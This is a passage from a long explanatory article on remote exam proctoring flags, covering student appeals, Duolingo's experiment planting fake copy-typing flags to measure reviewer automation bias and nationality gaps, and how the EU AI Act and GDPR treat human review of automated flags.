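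If a student turns her head out of habit, the software may flag her in every exam. An instructor who sees four flagged exams may think the case against her is four times as strong as it would be with one, when the software has only detected the same habit four times.

The other complaint, in the Office's *Case Summaries*, began with log-in times that made investigators think a student had seen the questions in advance. The student said they had drafted answers to likely questions beforehand and adapted them quickly. The investigators asked for a mock exam on the spot, and the meeting became so distressing that the student's tutor ended it. The student then sought emergency medical help. The investigators still imposed a penalty. The student lost an internal appeal, but the Adjudicator upheld the complaint.

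### What students argue in Dutch appeals

Several Dutch students have appealed fraud findings based partly on where they looked. At the Open Universiteit, a distance-learning university, the invigilator who assesses the recording decides whether there was an irregularity, because the software can't establish one, according to a 2023 appeal file. These cases, like Broward's, are therefore about how a person interpreted the footage.

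In a 2025 appeal at the Open Universiteit, the examiners had concluded from sounds and eye movements that a second person was in the room. They also cited frequent glances to the left, an incomplete room scan and a badly placed second camera. The student called this a subjective interpretation of the recording and argued there was no evidence that anyone had influenced her result. In another Open Universiteit appeal, the student said she looked around to concentrate, or because of stress and distraction, and had rushed the room scan without meaning to deceive anyone.

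A third student, in a 2026 Open Universiteit appeal, argued that the examiners should have investigated her alternative explanation more carefully. She also said that failing the exam made cheating unlikely, which is a weak argument because people who cheat can still fail. She had a stronger case for a careful investigation, since she said the penalties would delay her studies and take away exam attempts, and might end her degree.

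Students who had cheated could make most of these arguments too. But the examiners in the first case had more evidence than a glance. A clearly audible second voice would be corroborating evidence. The poor room scan and the camera position are weaker evidence. They make it harder to rule out cheating, but a nervous student could easily get both wrong.

A student may also have to explain footage without seeing it. In an appeal published by Erasmus University Rotterdam (2023), a student said that the examination board had asked her to explain what a recording showed without letting her see the recording or her exam. She felt ambushed. California's bar candidates had to answer their notices under similar conditions. Hardly anyone remembers a particular glance from an exam weeks earlier, so a vague answer is weak evidence of guilt.

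In February 2022, an examiner at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported twelve students after a closed-book exam on dental implants. The report drew on their answers to the open questions as well as Proctorio's recordings. The answers are a better place to start because nerves would be a poor explanation for, say, identical mistakes by several students.

### Did unreviewed flags lead to punishment?

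The low review rates don't support EFF's claim that schools were punishing students on flags alone. Those rates measure the share of flags that somebody checked, rather than the share of punishments that schools imposed without a check.

Suppose an instructor receives 100 flags, checks 11 of them and accuses four of the flagged students. If the instructor ignores the other 89 flags, every accusation follows a review, even though the review rate is only 11%. But if the instructor also accuses five of the 89 students without watching their recordings, five of the nine accusations rest on a flag alone. EFF's claim could therefore be true if only about one unreviewed flag in 18 ended in punishment. Neither ProctorU's figure nor the Iowa audit shows whether the real number of such cases was closer to five or to zero.

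The evidence suggests that most flags lead to no further action. The University of Sydney referred fewer than 3% of ProctorU's reports in 2021 as possible misconduct. Iowa's auditors worried that unreviewed alerts would let cheating go undetected, which assumes that instructors had ignored them. *Examining the Examiners* (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 102 students who, going by their answers, had taken at least 337 proctored exams between them. Only two said that proctoring software had accused them of cheating.

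That survey is small, and its participants came from Reddit and a paid research panel. Some of their exams used only a lockdown browser or a live proctor, so those exams may have produced no flags. The results make it unlikely that instructors routinely turn flags into accusations, but they can't show how many of the accusations are made without review.

EFF could better support the narrower claim that some students have been punished this way. The TikTok case is an example, if the student's account is accurate. The proctoring companies can't settle the larger claim by publishing review rates, as EFF asked them to, because they don't know which students a university punished. A university could settle it for its own students by checking, in each misconduct case that began with a flag, whether anyone watched the recording before accusing the student.

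### The instructor's side

Some exam organisers tell candidates in advance that looking away will count against them. ICAS, the Scottish accountancy body, lists "continuously looking around" and looking at hands or wrists among the behaviours that its invigilation software will report to the Assessment Board. A candidate who has read this and keeps looking around has at least ignored a warning. Under such a rule, the examiner also doesn't have to prove what was outside the camera's view, which is often impossible.

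The finding at Broward is easiest to defend if the directions told students to keep their eyes on the screen. In that case the video showed the student breaking them, and "noncompliance with directions" was an accurate description. But the penalty should also have fit that lesser charge. A zero is a common penalty for cheating, and the student received one without the college finding that she had cheated. A supervised retake would have suited the evidence better. The college would also have needed to apply the rule to any unflagged students who looked down just as often.

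The same behaviour can also be an early sign of real cheating. PQ Magazine's *Disciplinary committee orders student's removal* reports a 2024 case at ACCA, an international accountancy body, in which proctors ended a student's exam partway through. The disciplinary committee found that he had failed to keep his eyes on the screen as instructed. It also saw him continue taking notes after a request to pan the camera, heard him whispering with someone and saw another person in the recording. His looking away from the screen was a good reason to investigate further, and doing so gave the committee much stronger evidence.

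Instructors may also think that proctoring finds cheats they used to miss. According to GBH's *Reports of cheating at colleges soar during the pandemic* (2021), reports of cheating at Middle Tennessee State University rose by more than 79% between fall 2019 and spring 2021, after the university had adopted proctoring tools that flag possible cheating. Baily, who spoke to GBH about the university's experience, didn't believe that more students had started cheating, and thought the new systems were catching more of those who did. Baily may be right, but reports would also rise if the software flagged more honest students and instructors passed the flags on, so the increase alone can't show how many cheats the university found.

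### What students fear

Students usually can't tell whether their instructor ignores flags, checks them or acts on them without checking. One of the 102 students in the 2021 survey feared that "any little movement or sound" might trigger the system. Sixty-five of the students agreed that proctoring made them less likely to cheat, which gives some support to instructors who use it as a deterrent, although 61 thought they could still cheat.

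In *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, Woldeab and Brothen (2021) tested whether worrying about a wrongful flag affects grades. They surveyed 237 students in a large online course at a US university, all of whom took their exams with Proctorio. This worry had almost no correlation with scores on any of the four exams. Students who were more anxious about proctored exams scored slightly lower, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for general test anxiety.

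The study had no unproctored group, so it can't show what the students would have scored without the camera. The 237 students who took the survey also earned higher marks than classmates who skipped it, and the most worried students may have been among those who skipped it.

In the course evaluation, 22 students, without being prompted, mentioned anxiety or worry about the exam, and seven of them were worried about accusations or flags. Woldeab and Brothen report the 22 as 6.6%, which is their share of everyone who finished the course. Only the 155 students who filled in the evaluation had a chance to mention it, and the 22 were 14% of them. One of the seven had closed an email tab that opened by itself during the exam and thought the video would make this clear, but the instructor would have to watch it.

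The fear can be much stronger among students whose disabilities affect how they move. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 US students with official test accommodations. One worried about looking away to use the scrap paper the exam allowed. Another wondered whether she could close her eyes to picture something she had learned. A student with ADHD tried to sit completely still, which made her more anxious and made keeping still harder. Seven of the 16 said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their movements had hurt their concentration. Kwapisz and colleagues don't claim that the interviews represent disabled students in general. Several participants accepted proctoring as necessary to prevent cheating.

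Some students tried to influence the reviewer. One held up his pain medication and explained to the camera why he had left his seat, and sometimes he also emailed his instructor. Another rushed through her exams so that her instructor would have less footage to review and the software would have less time to flag her, but finishing unusually fast can also draw a flag.

The student who rushed had reason to worry about the number of flags. She leans towards the screen and uses a magnifier to see better, and the software flags her for it. One exam ended halfway through because she had reached the maximum number of flags. She explained the magnifier to the live proctor, who replied that the flags followed procedure. She later retook the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less often.

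## Do trained reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Trained reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes. In the most direct test so far, researchers planted false flags among the recordings that trained reviewers were checking as part of their normal work. The reviewers rejected half of the false flags. A few months later, under stricter instructions, they rejected 71%.

Duolingo staff ran the test. The company makes the language-learning app and also sells a remote English exam that candidates can use to apply to universities. Its staff also wrote most of the other research on how exam reviewers handle flags. They can see recordings and decisions that outsiders can't, but the company wants its exam to look secure and chooses what to publish. The result with the false flags is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe than a vendor's accuracy claim.

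### How Duolingo reviews a session

Nobody watches candidates while they take the Duolingo English Test. The webcam, microphone and screen recording run throughout, and a phone or tablet films the computer and keyboard. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), software then compares written answers with internet text and earlier candidates' answers, looks for writing that a language model probably produced, and checks the audio for notification sounds from phones and other devices. It also compares typing and mouse movements across accounts, because someone who sits the test for several customers tends to type the same way each time.

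Reviewers, whom Duolingo calls proctors, see these flags as they watch the recording and decide whether to certify the score. The process takes up to 48 hours. Candidates can appeal certain invalid results within 72 hours, and Duolingo promises an answer within four business days.

It is unclear how many people review each session. According to the manual, at least two independent reviewers check every session, and a senior colleague joins them when necessary. But the blog TOEFL Resources, in an undated post about a question-and-answer session on the test's security, reported that one proctor reviewed about 90% of tests and two proctors reviewed about 10%. Duolingo's advert for proctors, which was on a job site in July 2026, fits the blog's account better. It describes the proctor as the first person to evaluate a session, with only complex or borderline cases going to a second reviewer.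 The practice may have changed between these accounts. The number of reviewers matters a lot to an honest candidate who is falsely flagged, because a second reviewer may notice a mistake that the first one missed.

### The fake flags

The experiment used flags for copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source, such as an answer on a phone beside the keyboard. Duolingo's detector measures how long a candidate holds each key and pauses between keys, and looks for rhythms that fit transcribing better than composing. At the threshold used in the experiment, it flags an estimated 1% of candidates who aren't copy-typing.

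A reviewer can't check this kind of rhythm by eye. Duolingo therefore tells its reviewers to treat the flag as a preliminary alert, watch the recording for separate evidence of copying, and reject the flag if they find none.

*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) tested whether trained reviewers catch the software's mistakes. The researchers randomly selected 170 sessions in which the detector had raised no copy-typing flag and reviewers had found no misconduct, excluding any that had gone to a second level of review as borderline or complex. The candidates already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't affect them. The researchers attached fake copy-typing flags to these sessions and mixed them with sessions that had real flags. The reviewers didn't know that any of the flags were fake.

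The first study ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. The guidelines at the time told reviewers to check the relevant parts of the video for suspicious behaviour, including irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. The reviewers rejected 50% of the fake flags and upheld the rest.

On March 28, Duolingo removed irregular typing patterns from the list in its guidelines and added external resources, such as a phone or notes. It also told reviewers not to apply the flag if they saw no suspicious behaviour. The researchers repeated the experiment from July 15 to 31. They used 170 different sessions, partly because reviewers might have recognised the old ones. This time the reviewers rejected 71%.

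Removing typing patterns from the list made sense, because a reviewer who cited them would only have been repeating the flag. But the revised list still includes irregular eye movements, so a reviewer could still uphold a false flag because a candidate glances at the keyboard a lot.

Belzak and colleagues can't be sure that the new guidelines caused the whole improvement. The two studies were five months apart, the test's visual design changed in between, and the reviewers may have improved for other reasons. The detector's scores for the two sets of sessions were very similar, which makes it less likely that the second set was easier. The article appeared in a conference volume for works in progress, and it doesn't report how many reviewers took part.

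### How much did the flag itself matter?

Duolingo's reviewers had cleared all 170 sessions before the first study. When reviewers saw the same recordings with a fake flag added, they upheld the flag in about 85 of them. The recordings hadn't changed, so the flag is the obvious explanation for the different decisions.

A stricter test would also have sent some of the recordings back without a flag, because reviewers don't always agree and a second reviewer might have objected to a few sessions anyway. Objections to half of them would have been very unlikely, though, because Duolingo could hardly run an exam in which a second review overturned half of its certified scores.

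The article's discussion section understates the problem. It gives the share of fake flags that reviewers accepted as "roughly one in three", which fits only the second study. In the first, they accepted one in two.

A reviewer could go wrong here by accepting the flag with hardly any checking, which is automation bias, or by checking the recording but noticing mainly what fits the flag. The summary in the conference's online anthology calls the problem "confirmation bias", which is closer to the second explanation. The experiment can't show which error occurred, because it recorded what reviewers decided and not what they watched. Reviewers who skip the recording need more time or closer supervision, while those who over-interpret it need clearer rules about what counts as evidence. The improvement after Duolingo changed its rules suggests that at least some reviewers were over-interpreting.

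The reviewers' trust in the software was also partly reasonable. If most of the copy-typing flags in their normal work are correct, a reviewer who tends to accept them will usually be right. Their mistakes harm the minority of honest candidates who are flagged.

### What this means for honest candidates

If 10,000 honest people take the test, the detector flags 100 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Reviewers who treat these flags as they treated the fake ones would uphold 50 under the old guidelines and 29 under the revised ones.

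Reviewers help a great deal, since all 100 flags would stand without them. But in this example, 29 honest people still end up with an upheld flag even though a trained person checks every one. The example also covers only one kind of flag, and candidates can also be flagged for looking away or for sounds in the room.

A second reviewer would help if the manual is right that both have to agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 25 of the 100 false flags would remain under the old guidelines and about eight under the new ones. But their mistakes are probably related, because both see the same flag and the same ambiguous recording, so the real figures would lie between these and the figures for one reviewer.

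An upheld copy-typing flag is also hard to appeal, because a candidate flagged for typing too evenly can say little more than that this is how they type. A candidate flagged because a poster was mistaken for a person can at least point to the poster.

### Did the stricter guidelines let cheats through?

Belzak and colleagues also measured how often reviewers rejected genuine copy-typing flags, meaning ones the detector itself raised during the same periods. Reviewers rejected 9% before the guidelines changed and 13% afterwards. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because reviewers caught more false flags but also became more likely to dismiss valid ones.

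That is one possible reading, but some genuine flags are false positives too, and reviewers are supposed to reject those. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the genuine flags that reviewers rejected were correct. The table uses their numbers to show how much this matters. It takes 1,000 genuine flags, of which reviewers would reject 90 under the old guidelines and 130 under the new ones, and assumes that reviewers reject false positives as often as they rejected the fakes.

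| Of 1,000 genuine flags | Old guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| If 180 are false: false flags rejected | 90 | 128 |
| If 180 are false: correct flags rejected | 0 | 2 |
| If 50 are false: false flags rejected | 25 | 36 |
| If 50 are false: correct flags rejected | 65 | 94 |

If 18% of the flags were false, nearly all the additional flags rejected under the new guidelines would be false ones that reviewers used to uphold. If only 5% were false, the new guidelines would clear 11 more honest candidates per 1,000 flags, but also 29 more copy-typists.

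The share of false flags depends on how many people copy-type, which the article doesn't estimate. At a 1% false-positive rate, an 18% share would mean about 450 correct flags for every 10,000 honest candidates. That would be a lot of copy-typing, but not absurd for an exam that people take at home and that can decide a university application. With less copying, the share would be higher than 18%. Reviewers who rejected half of the false flags would then have rejected more than 9% of all genuine flags under the old guidelines, so they must have been worse at spotting real false positives than fake ones.

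Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of cheating to answer this question. Duolingo could pay people to copy-type during a practice exam and see how many of the correct flags its reviewers reject.

### Are fake flags like real mistakes?

The fake flags probably made the reviewers' job easier than real false positives do. The researchers placed them on randomly chosen clean sessions, whereas the detector wrongly flags a candidate because something about the typing looks like transcription.

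The detector had rated the typing in the experiment's sessions as very unlike copying, with an average score of about −6 on a logarithmic scale, or a probability of roughly 0.2%. A candidate whom the detector actually flags by mistake has a much higher score. She may type slowly and evenly because the keyboard is unfamiliar or because she works out each sentence in her head first, and she may look down at the keys after every few words. On video, she would look more like someone copying text than most of the 170 did.

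Research outside Duolingo supports this concern. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) tested whether typing patterns distinguish people who compose an answer from people who paraphrase or transcribe one from ChatGPT. Kumar, who leads a Bucknell University group working on the same idea, cautions that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself. The group lists possible false positives and differences in keyboards and typing habits among the method's limitations. These differences would produce the same mistakes repeatedly for the same people, which random fake flags can't imitate.

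The selection of sessions had a similar effect. Earlier reviewers had cleared all of them, and the researchers had excluded the borderline cases, so the sample was less likely to include sessions in which an honest candidate looked a bit suspicious.

On balance, the figures of 50% and 71% are more likely to overstate than understate how many real false positives reviewers catch. They could be too low if real false flags come with more convincing innocent explanations, such as a candidate who visibly types with two fingers, because an attentive reviewer could then see why the software got it wrong. But this would help only if the reviewer thought to look for an explanation, and many reviewers upheld flags on sessions where there was nothing to explain.

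The results also may not apply to other kinds of flags. Reviewers would probably reject nearly all fake flags for a second person in the room. Flags for looking away are more like copy-typing flags, because an honest candidate's recording often contains something that fits the flag.

### Candidates of different nationalities

In the first study, reviewers were much more likely to uphold a fake flag against a Chinese candidate than against a Western one. Belzak and colleagues compared the three largest groups in their data and counted American, Canadian and French candidates as Western. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and group sizes they report.

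| Candidates | Fake flags rejected, old guidelines | Fake flags rejected, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 of 25 (68%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Chinese | 5 of 28 (18%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Indian | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| All nationalities | about 85 of 170 (50%) | about 120 of 170 (71%) |

The groups are tiny, but in the first study chance alone would produce a gap this large between Chinese and Western candidates less than once in a thousand times (p < .001). If the detector had wrongly flagged 100 honest candidates from each group, reviewers would have upheld 82 of the flags against Chinese candidates and 32 of those against Western ones.

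The gap was much smaller under the revised guidelines and no longer statistically significant. Chinese candidates gained the most. The rate for Indian candidates rose from 40% to 58%, but with so few people this could easily be chance, and in the second study they still did significantly worse than Western candidates.

The article is inconsistent about the Western group. Its results section reports that the rise from 68% to 87% was not statistically significant (p = .104), but its discussion section describes the rise as significant. The results section is almost certainly right, because its p-value matches the one calculated from the counts. If reviewers had rejected two more fake flags on Western candidates in the second study, the rise would have been significant at the usual .05 threshold, so neither description should be given much weight.

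The samples also had different mixes of nationalities. The second contained 17 Chinese candidates instead of 28, which would have raised the overall rejection rate even if reviewers had judged the same way. This accounts for only about two of the 21 percentage points.

It is unknown why reviewers treated the groups differently. Belzak and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the backgrounds of candidates and reviewers. Of Duolingo's reviewers, 46% come from the Americas, 24% from Europe and only 13% from Asia. An earlier study by Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) is consistent with this. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* found that reviewers were generally less likely to find violations by candidates of similar nationality to their own than by others. Gender and age didn't seem to affect their decisions.

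Belzak, Burstein and von Davier also found signs that decisions based on AI flags were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human judgment alone, though they want more research before relying on this finding. It could be true even though, with the fake flags, the gap between Chinese and Western candidates appeared in decisions about an AI flag. When a flag is correct and the recording shows a phone, reviewers of any nationality will uphold it, so there is little room for bias. When the flag is wrong, the reviewer has to interpret an ambiguous recording, and a glance may look more suspicious on an unfamiliar face. In that case AI flags would reduce bias in decisions about people who cheated but not about people who didn't.

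Another possible explanation is that candidates from some countries learn to type differently or look at the keyboard more often. Reviewers may also have seen more genuine copy-typing flags for some nationalities and drawn conclusions about individuals from them, which would be unfair to honest candidates. The fake-flag experiment didn't compare Asian reviewers with the others, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

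### How often reviewers agree with each other

A candidate's result can also depend on who reviews the session. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024) found in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High‐Stakes Assessments* that some of Duolingo's reviewers were consistently lenient and others consistently strict.

On its blog, Duolingo describes the differences in this research as small to moderate. They were about as large as the differences between medical professionals measuring patients' breathing rates, or between emergency nurses judging how ill a patient is. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring, since a nurse can usually examine the patient again.

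Reviewers agreed more often about plagiarism than about excessive looking away, as one would expect. Duolingo's software shows reviewers the text that overlaps with a source, so they can compare the two and decide whether the overlap is common phrasing or copying. With looking away, they have to decide how much is too much and what the candidate was doing. People also look at arbitrary spots while they think, as Belzak, Lockwood and Attali themselves point out. Duolingo finds the pattern encouraging because candidates found guilty of cheating face suspension from the test, while looking away has milder consequences. But someone who looked away to think can still lose a certified score, possibly just before an application deadline.

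The differences between reviewers shrank over time, by more than half on one measure for decisions about looking away. Duolingo says this is probably because it retrained reviewers whose decisions were unusual (such as those who found too many candidates looking away), introduced automated tools, and investigated the cause whenever variation rose. It still produces monthly reports on each reviewer's decisions over the past year and sends outliers to retrain with senior colleagues.

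More agreement among reviewers makes the exam fairer in one sense, because fewer candidates lose out through bad luck with their reviewer, but it doesn't make their decisions correct. Duolingo's calibration tool gives several reviewers the same sessions and immediately shows each of them what most of the others decided. If most reviewers misread a certain kind of glance, the rest would learn to misread it too. In the first fake-flag study, a reviewer who rejected 95% of the fake copy-typing flags would have been right almost every time but would still have looked like an outlier.

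The job advert describes a better check, in which monthly practice sets measure reviewers' accuracy against expert judgment. This depends on the experts being right, and they have only the same recordings as the reviewers. Duolingo could measure accuracy more reliably using sessions where it staged the cheating or inserted the flag itself, because it would know what happened.

Time pressure may also lead reviewers to uphold more flags, because they need to find only one suspicious moment to uphold a flag but should check everything it covers before rejecting it. Duolingo expects reviewers to finish within a set range of times and tracks the average number of minutes they take for each type of decision. Its tracking also takes accuracy into account, and there are no published figures on whether hurried reviewers uphold more flags.

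### The 90% who agreed with the plagiarism detector

Duolingo's blog says automated tools make decisions more objective. As an example, it reports that about 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism.

The 90% figure could mean that the detector is right about nine times in ten, or that reviewers accept nearly anything it flags. Either would also make reviewers more consistent with each other, so a fall in variation between reviewers doesn't show which explanation is true.

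Under the old guidelines, reviewers upheld 91% of genuine copy-typing flags, but they also upheld half of the fake ones. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might have concluded that reviewers were confirming an accurate detector, when part of that agreement came from reviewers who would also have agreed with an inaccurate one.

Reviewers are probably better at catching false flags for plagiarism than for copy-typing, because they can see the matching text. An original answer with a fake plagiarism flag would show little or no overlap, so most reviewers would presumably reject the flag. Duolingo could test this with the method it has already used. Until it does, vendors' claims that reviewers confirm most of their flags deserve the same caution, including claims from companies that publish nothing about false flags.

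### A tool for finding glances

Reviewers disagree most about looking away, and Duolingo has built software to help them judge it. Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, describe a system in which a model estimates the direction of the candidate's gaze in each video frame. The reviewer sees these directions plotted as dots, one per frame, with the current frame in red. Selecting an area of the plot highlights every moment on the video timeline when the candidate was looking in roughly that direction.

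In a session like Hanna's, the reviewer could select the dots around her glance to the left and see every other time she looked the same way, without searching an hour of video for a habit. The tool doesn't classify any of these glances as suspicious.

The plot shows the angle of the gaze but not what the candidate was looking at, because the software has no information about where the camera is relative to the screen. For someone with a webcam on a second monitor, looking straight at the exam could appear as a steady look to one side. Shih and colleagues therefore warn against using the plot alone to decide whether someone was looking away.

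Eleven Duolingo reviewers tried the system on 300 sessions, without affecting the official results. They then rated five statements from 1 to 5, such as whether they felt comfortable using the tool, were confident that it gave them correct information and found it easy to fit into their work. Their answers were positive.

These ratings measured whether reviewers liked the tool, not whether they made better decisions with it. Their confidence that the information was correct is especially hard to interpret, because people who trust a tool too much would also give it a high score.

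Shih and colleagues knew this and proposed a proper comparison as the next step. One reviewer would use the plot to mark the moments when the test taker looked away, another would mark them without it, and the software would mark them by itself. A group of reviewers would then judge all the marked moments without the plot, and their majority view would count as the right answer. The tool would prove useful if the reviewer who used it did better than both the unaided reviewer and the software. The researchers expected the software alone to do badly.

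This comparison would still leave out any glance that all three methods missed, so it would overestimate the share of glances each one finds. The reference answer would also come from people watching the same video, with no independent record of where the candidate was looking. Shih and colleagues suggest that volunteers could sit an exam in front of carefully positioned cameras to provide that record. Even a perfect score would establish only that the candidate looked away, not that she was reading notes.

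By July 2025, Duolingo's technical manual listed a gaze display of this kind among its reviewers' tools, but the description included no accuracy figures.

### Older experiments on trusting machines

Psychologists found similar errors long before remote proctoring. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

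The fake-flag experiment tested only whether reviewers follow wrong advice. Reviewers might also overlook cheating because the software didn't flag it. This is less likely at Duolingo than at a service whose staff play only flagged clips, because Duolingo's reviewers watch the session from start to finish. But they may watch a session with no flags less carefully. Testing for this would require staged cheating that the software had missed.

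*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. People were less likely to follow wrong advice when the design forced them to think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, which is another reason not to choose proctoring tools by how much reviewers like them. A vendor could make reviewers think first by showing them the recording and revealing the flag only after they had noted their own view. ExamSoft described a similar blind review for its bar exams.

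Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), however, found that police officers trusted an AI's recommendations mainly when these matched their own professional judgment. If exam reviewers behave the same way, a flag would do the most harm to candidates who already look suspicious to the reviewer. That would fit the gap between nationalities, although neither study tested the connection.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) discusses automation bias as one of the main ethical challenges of using AI in exams. The Duolingo experiment measured how large that bias can be.

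### Would a course instructor do better?

Nobody appears to have tried planting fake flags in the recordings that course instructors review. Li and colleagues interviewed university teachers about proctoring and worked with teaching staff to design a tool that displays students' head and mouse movements at three levels of detail. The tool helps with reviewing, but it doesn't measure how often instructors wrongly uphold flags. Coghlan and colleagues warn that instructors may draw wrong inferences from flags, which is a plausible argument but not a finding.

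Duolingo's reviewers do the work regularly, follow written guidelines, practise on shared cases and get feedback when their decisions are unusual. They also know they should treat a copy-typing flag as a preliminary alert. Even so, they upheld half of the fake flags before the guidelines changed. An instructor who opens a few recordings a term, with no training and no rule about what counts as evidence, could easily do worse.

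Instructors have the advantage of knowing the exam and often the student, but this helps only if they use that knowledge before deciding. At Broward College, the professor who accused the student had never met her. Instructors may also be reluctant to accuse students they know, whereas Duolingo reviewers judge strangers.

A university could use a version of Duolingo's method to test whether its instructors catch false flags. It could take recordings from a finished course, with the students' permission, add fake flags to some of the clean ones and ask instructors from other courses which students they would report. No student's grade would be at risk. The university could also give half of the instructors a one-line rule that a flag without visible evidence doesn't count, to see whether the rule that helped Duolingo's reviewers also helps people who review only a few recordings a year.

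## What do laws, standards and universities require of the review?

Duolingo's reviewers rejected more false flags after the company told them to look for visible evidence, so the wording of a rule can matter. Most rules on proctoring require a person to be involved, but few specify what that person has to do. If Hanna's instructor opened the results page and accepted every flag without playing a clip, that would still satisfy some of the rules.

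### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists those uses, including software for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. The entry applies to tests in, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions, so it clearly covers Hanna's midterm. It is less clear whether it covers a bar exam, or a commercial language test whose scores universities use for admissions.

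The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In 2021 the testing industry's trade body sent the EU comments expressing "serious concerns" about the proposed Act, according to the Association of Test Publishers' *ATP Resources*.

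Proctoring software that scores students' behaviour probably doesn't qualify for the exemption in Article 6 of the EU AI Act, even if the vendor says it makes no determinations. The article exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated evaluation of someone's behaviour. A percentage calculated from a student's head movements fits that definition well.

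The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the university. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the university must assign the oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

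An instructor who accepts every flag defeats the purpose of these articles, but it is less clear who has broken them. The vendor could point to a warning on the results page and a button for dismissing flags. The university could say that it chose a trained instructor with the authority to drop the case. Its position would be weaker if it had given him 150 recordings and no time to watch them, because he would then have lacked support.

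The best argument against the university may be its less prominent duty under Article 26 to follow the vendor's instructions for using the software. If those instructions require someone to watch the recording before acting on a flag, a university whose instructors skip this step is misusing the product. A vendor's standard warning that a flag doesn't prove cheating would then have some legal force.

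For some systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar requirement for proctoring flags.

Two other provisions could help Hanna more directly. Vendors will have to state in the instructions how accurate their software is and which metrics they used, which should make it harder to advertise "95% accuracy" without explaining what the 95% refers to. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, so an instructor who expects to explain a zero has a good reason to watch the clip first.

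Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*, used a student proctoring system as their worked example of the documentation the Act requires. The vendor has to write this documentation before selling the product and keep it up to date, but some risks emerge only when customers use the software. For example, ProctorU found in its customers' data that some instructors don't review flags, which no laboratory test would have revealed. Golpayegani and colleagues also noted that the European technical standards meant to fill in the Act's risk-management requirements were still being prepared.

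### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to proctoring. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Failing a course would probably qualify. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

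Adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, a zero that Hanna's instructor gives without playing the clip is a solely automated decision, even if he types it in himself. Article 22 is the binding rule he most clearly breaks.

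The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in December 2023 in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued, much as proctoring vendors did to the US senators, that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything. The bank couldn't have explained how the score worked because it didn't know.

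Whether a suspicion score is a decision would therefore depend on how the instructor uses it. If he gives a zero to everyone in red, the score has determined the result. If he uses the ranking only to choose which recordings to open first, and judges each one by what it shows, it hasn't. It is much harder to classify an instructor who plays Hanna's clip but finds her glance furtive because her row is red, and who may sincerely believe that he made up his own mind.

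A court can measure how often reviewers accept automated results, but this rate can mislead. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The State Bar of California upheld a violation for only 1.5% of flagged candidates, so it can't have relied strongly on flags alone. A high rate is harder to interpret because careful reviewers working with an accurate detector would also produce one, as with Duolingo's copy-typing flags.

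A proctoring case would also differ from SCHUFA in who is responsible. SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account, whereas a proctoring vendor usually processes data for the university, which also chooses the settings. The university would probably be responsible for both the score and the grade, and couldn't simply refer Hanna to Proctorio. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result. A formula alone doesn't meet that requirement, and a red bar presumably doesn't either.

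### Regulators and courts on proctoring

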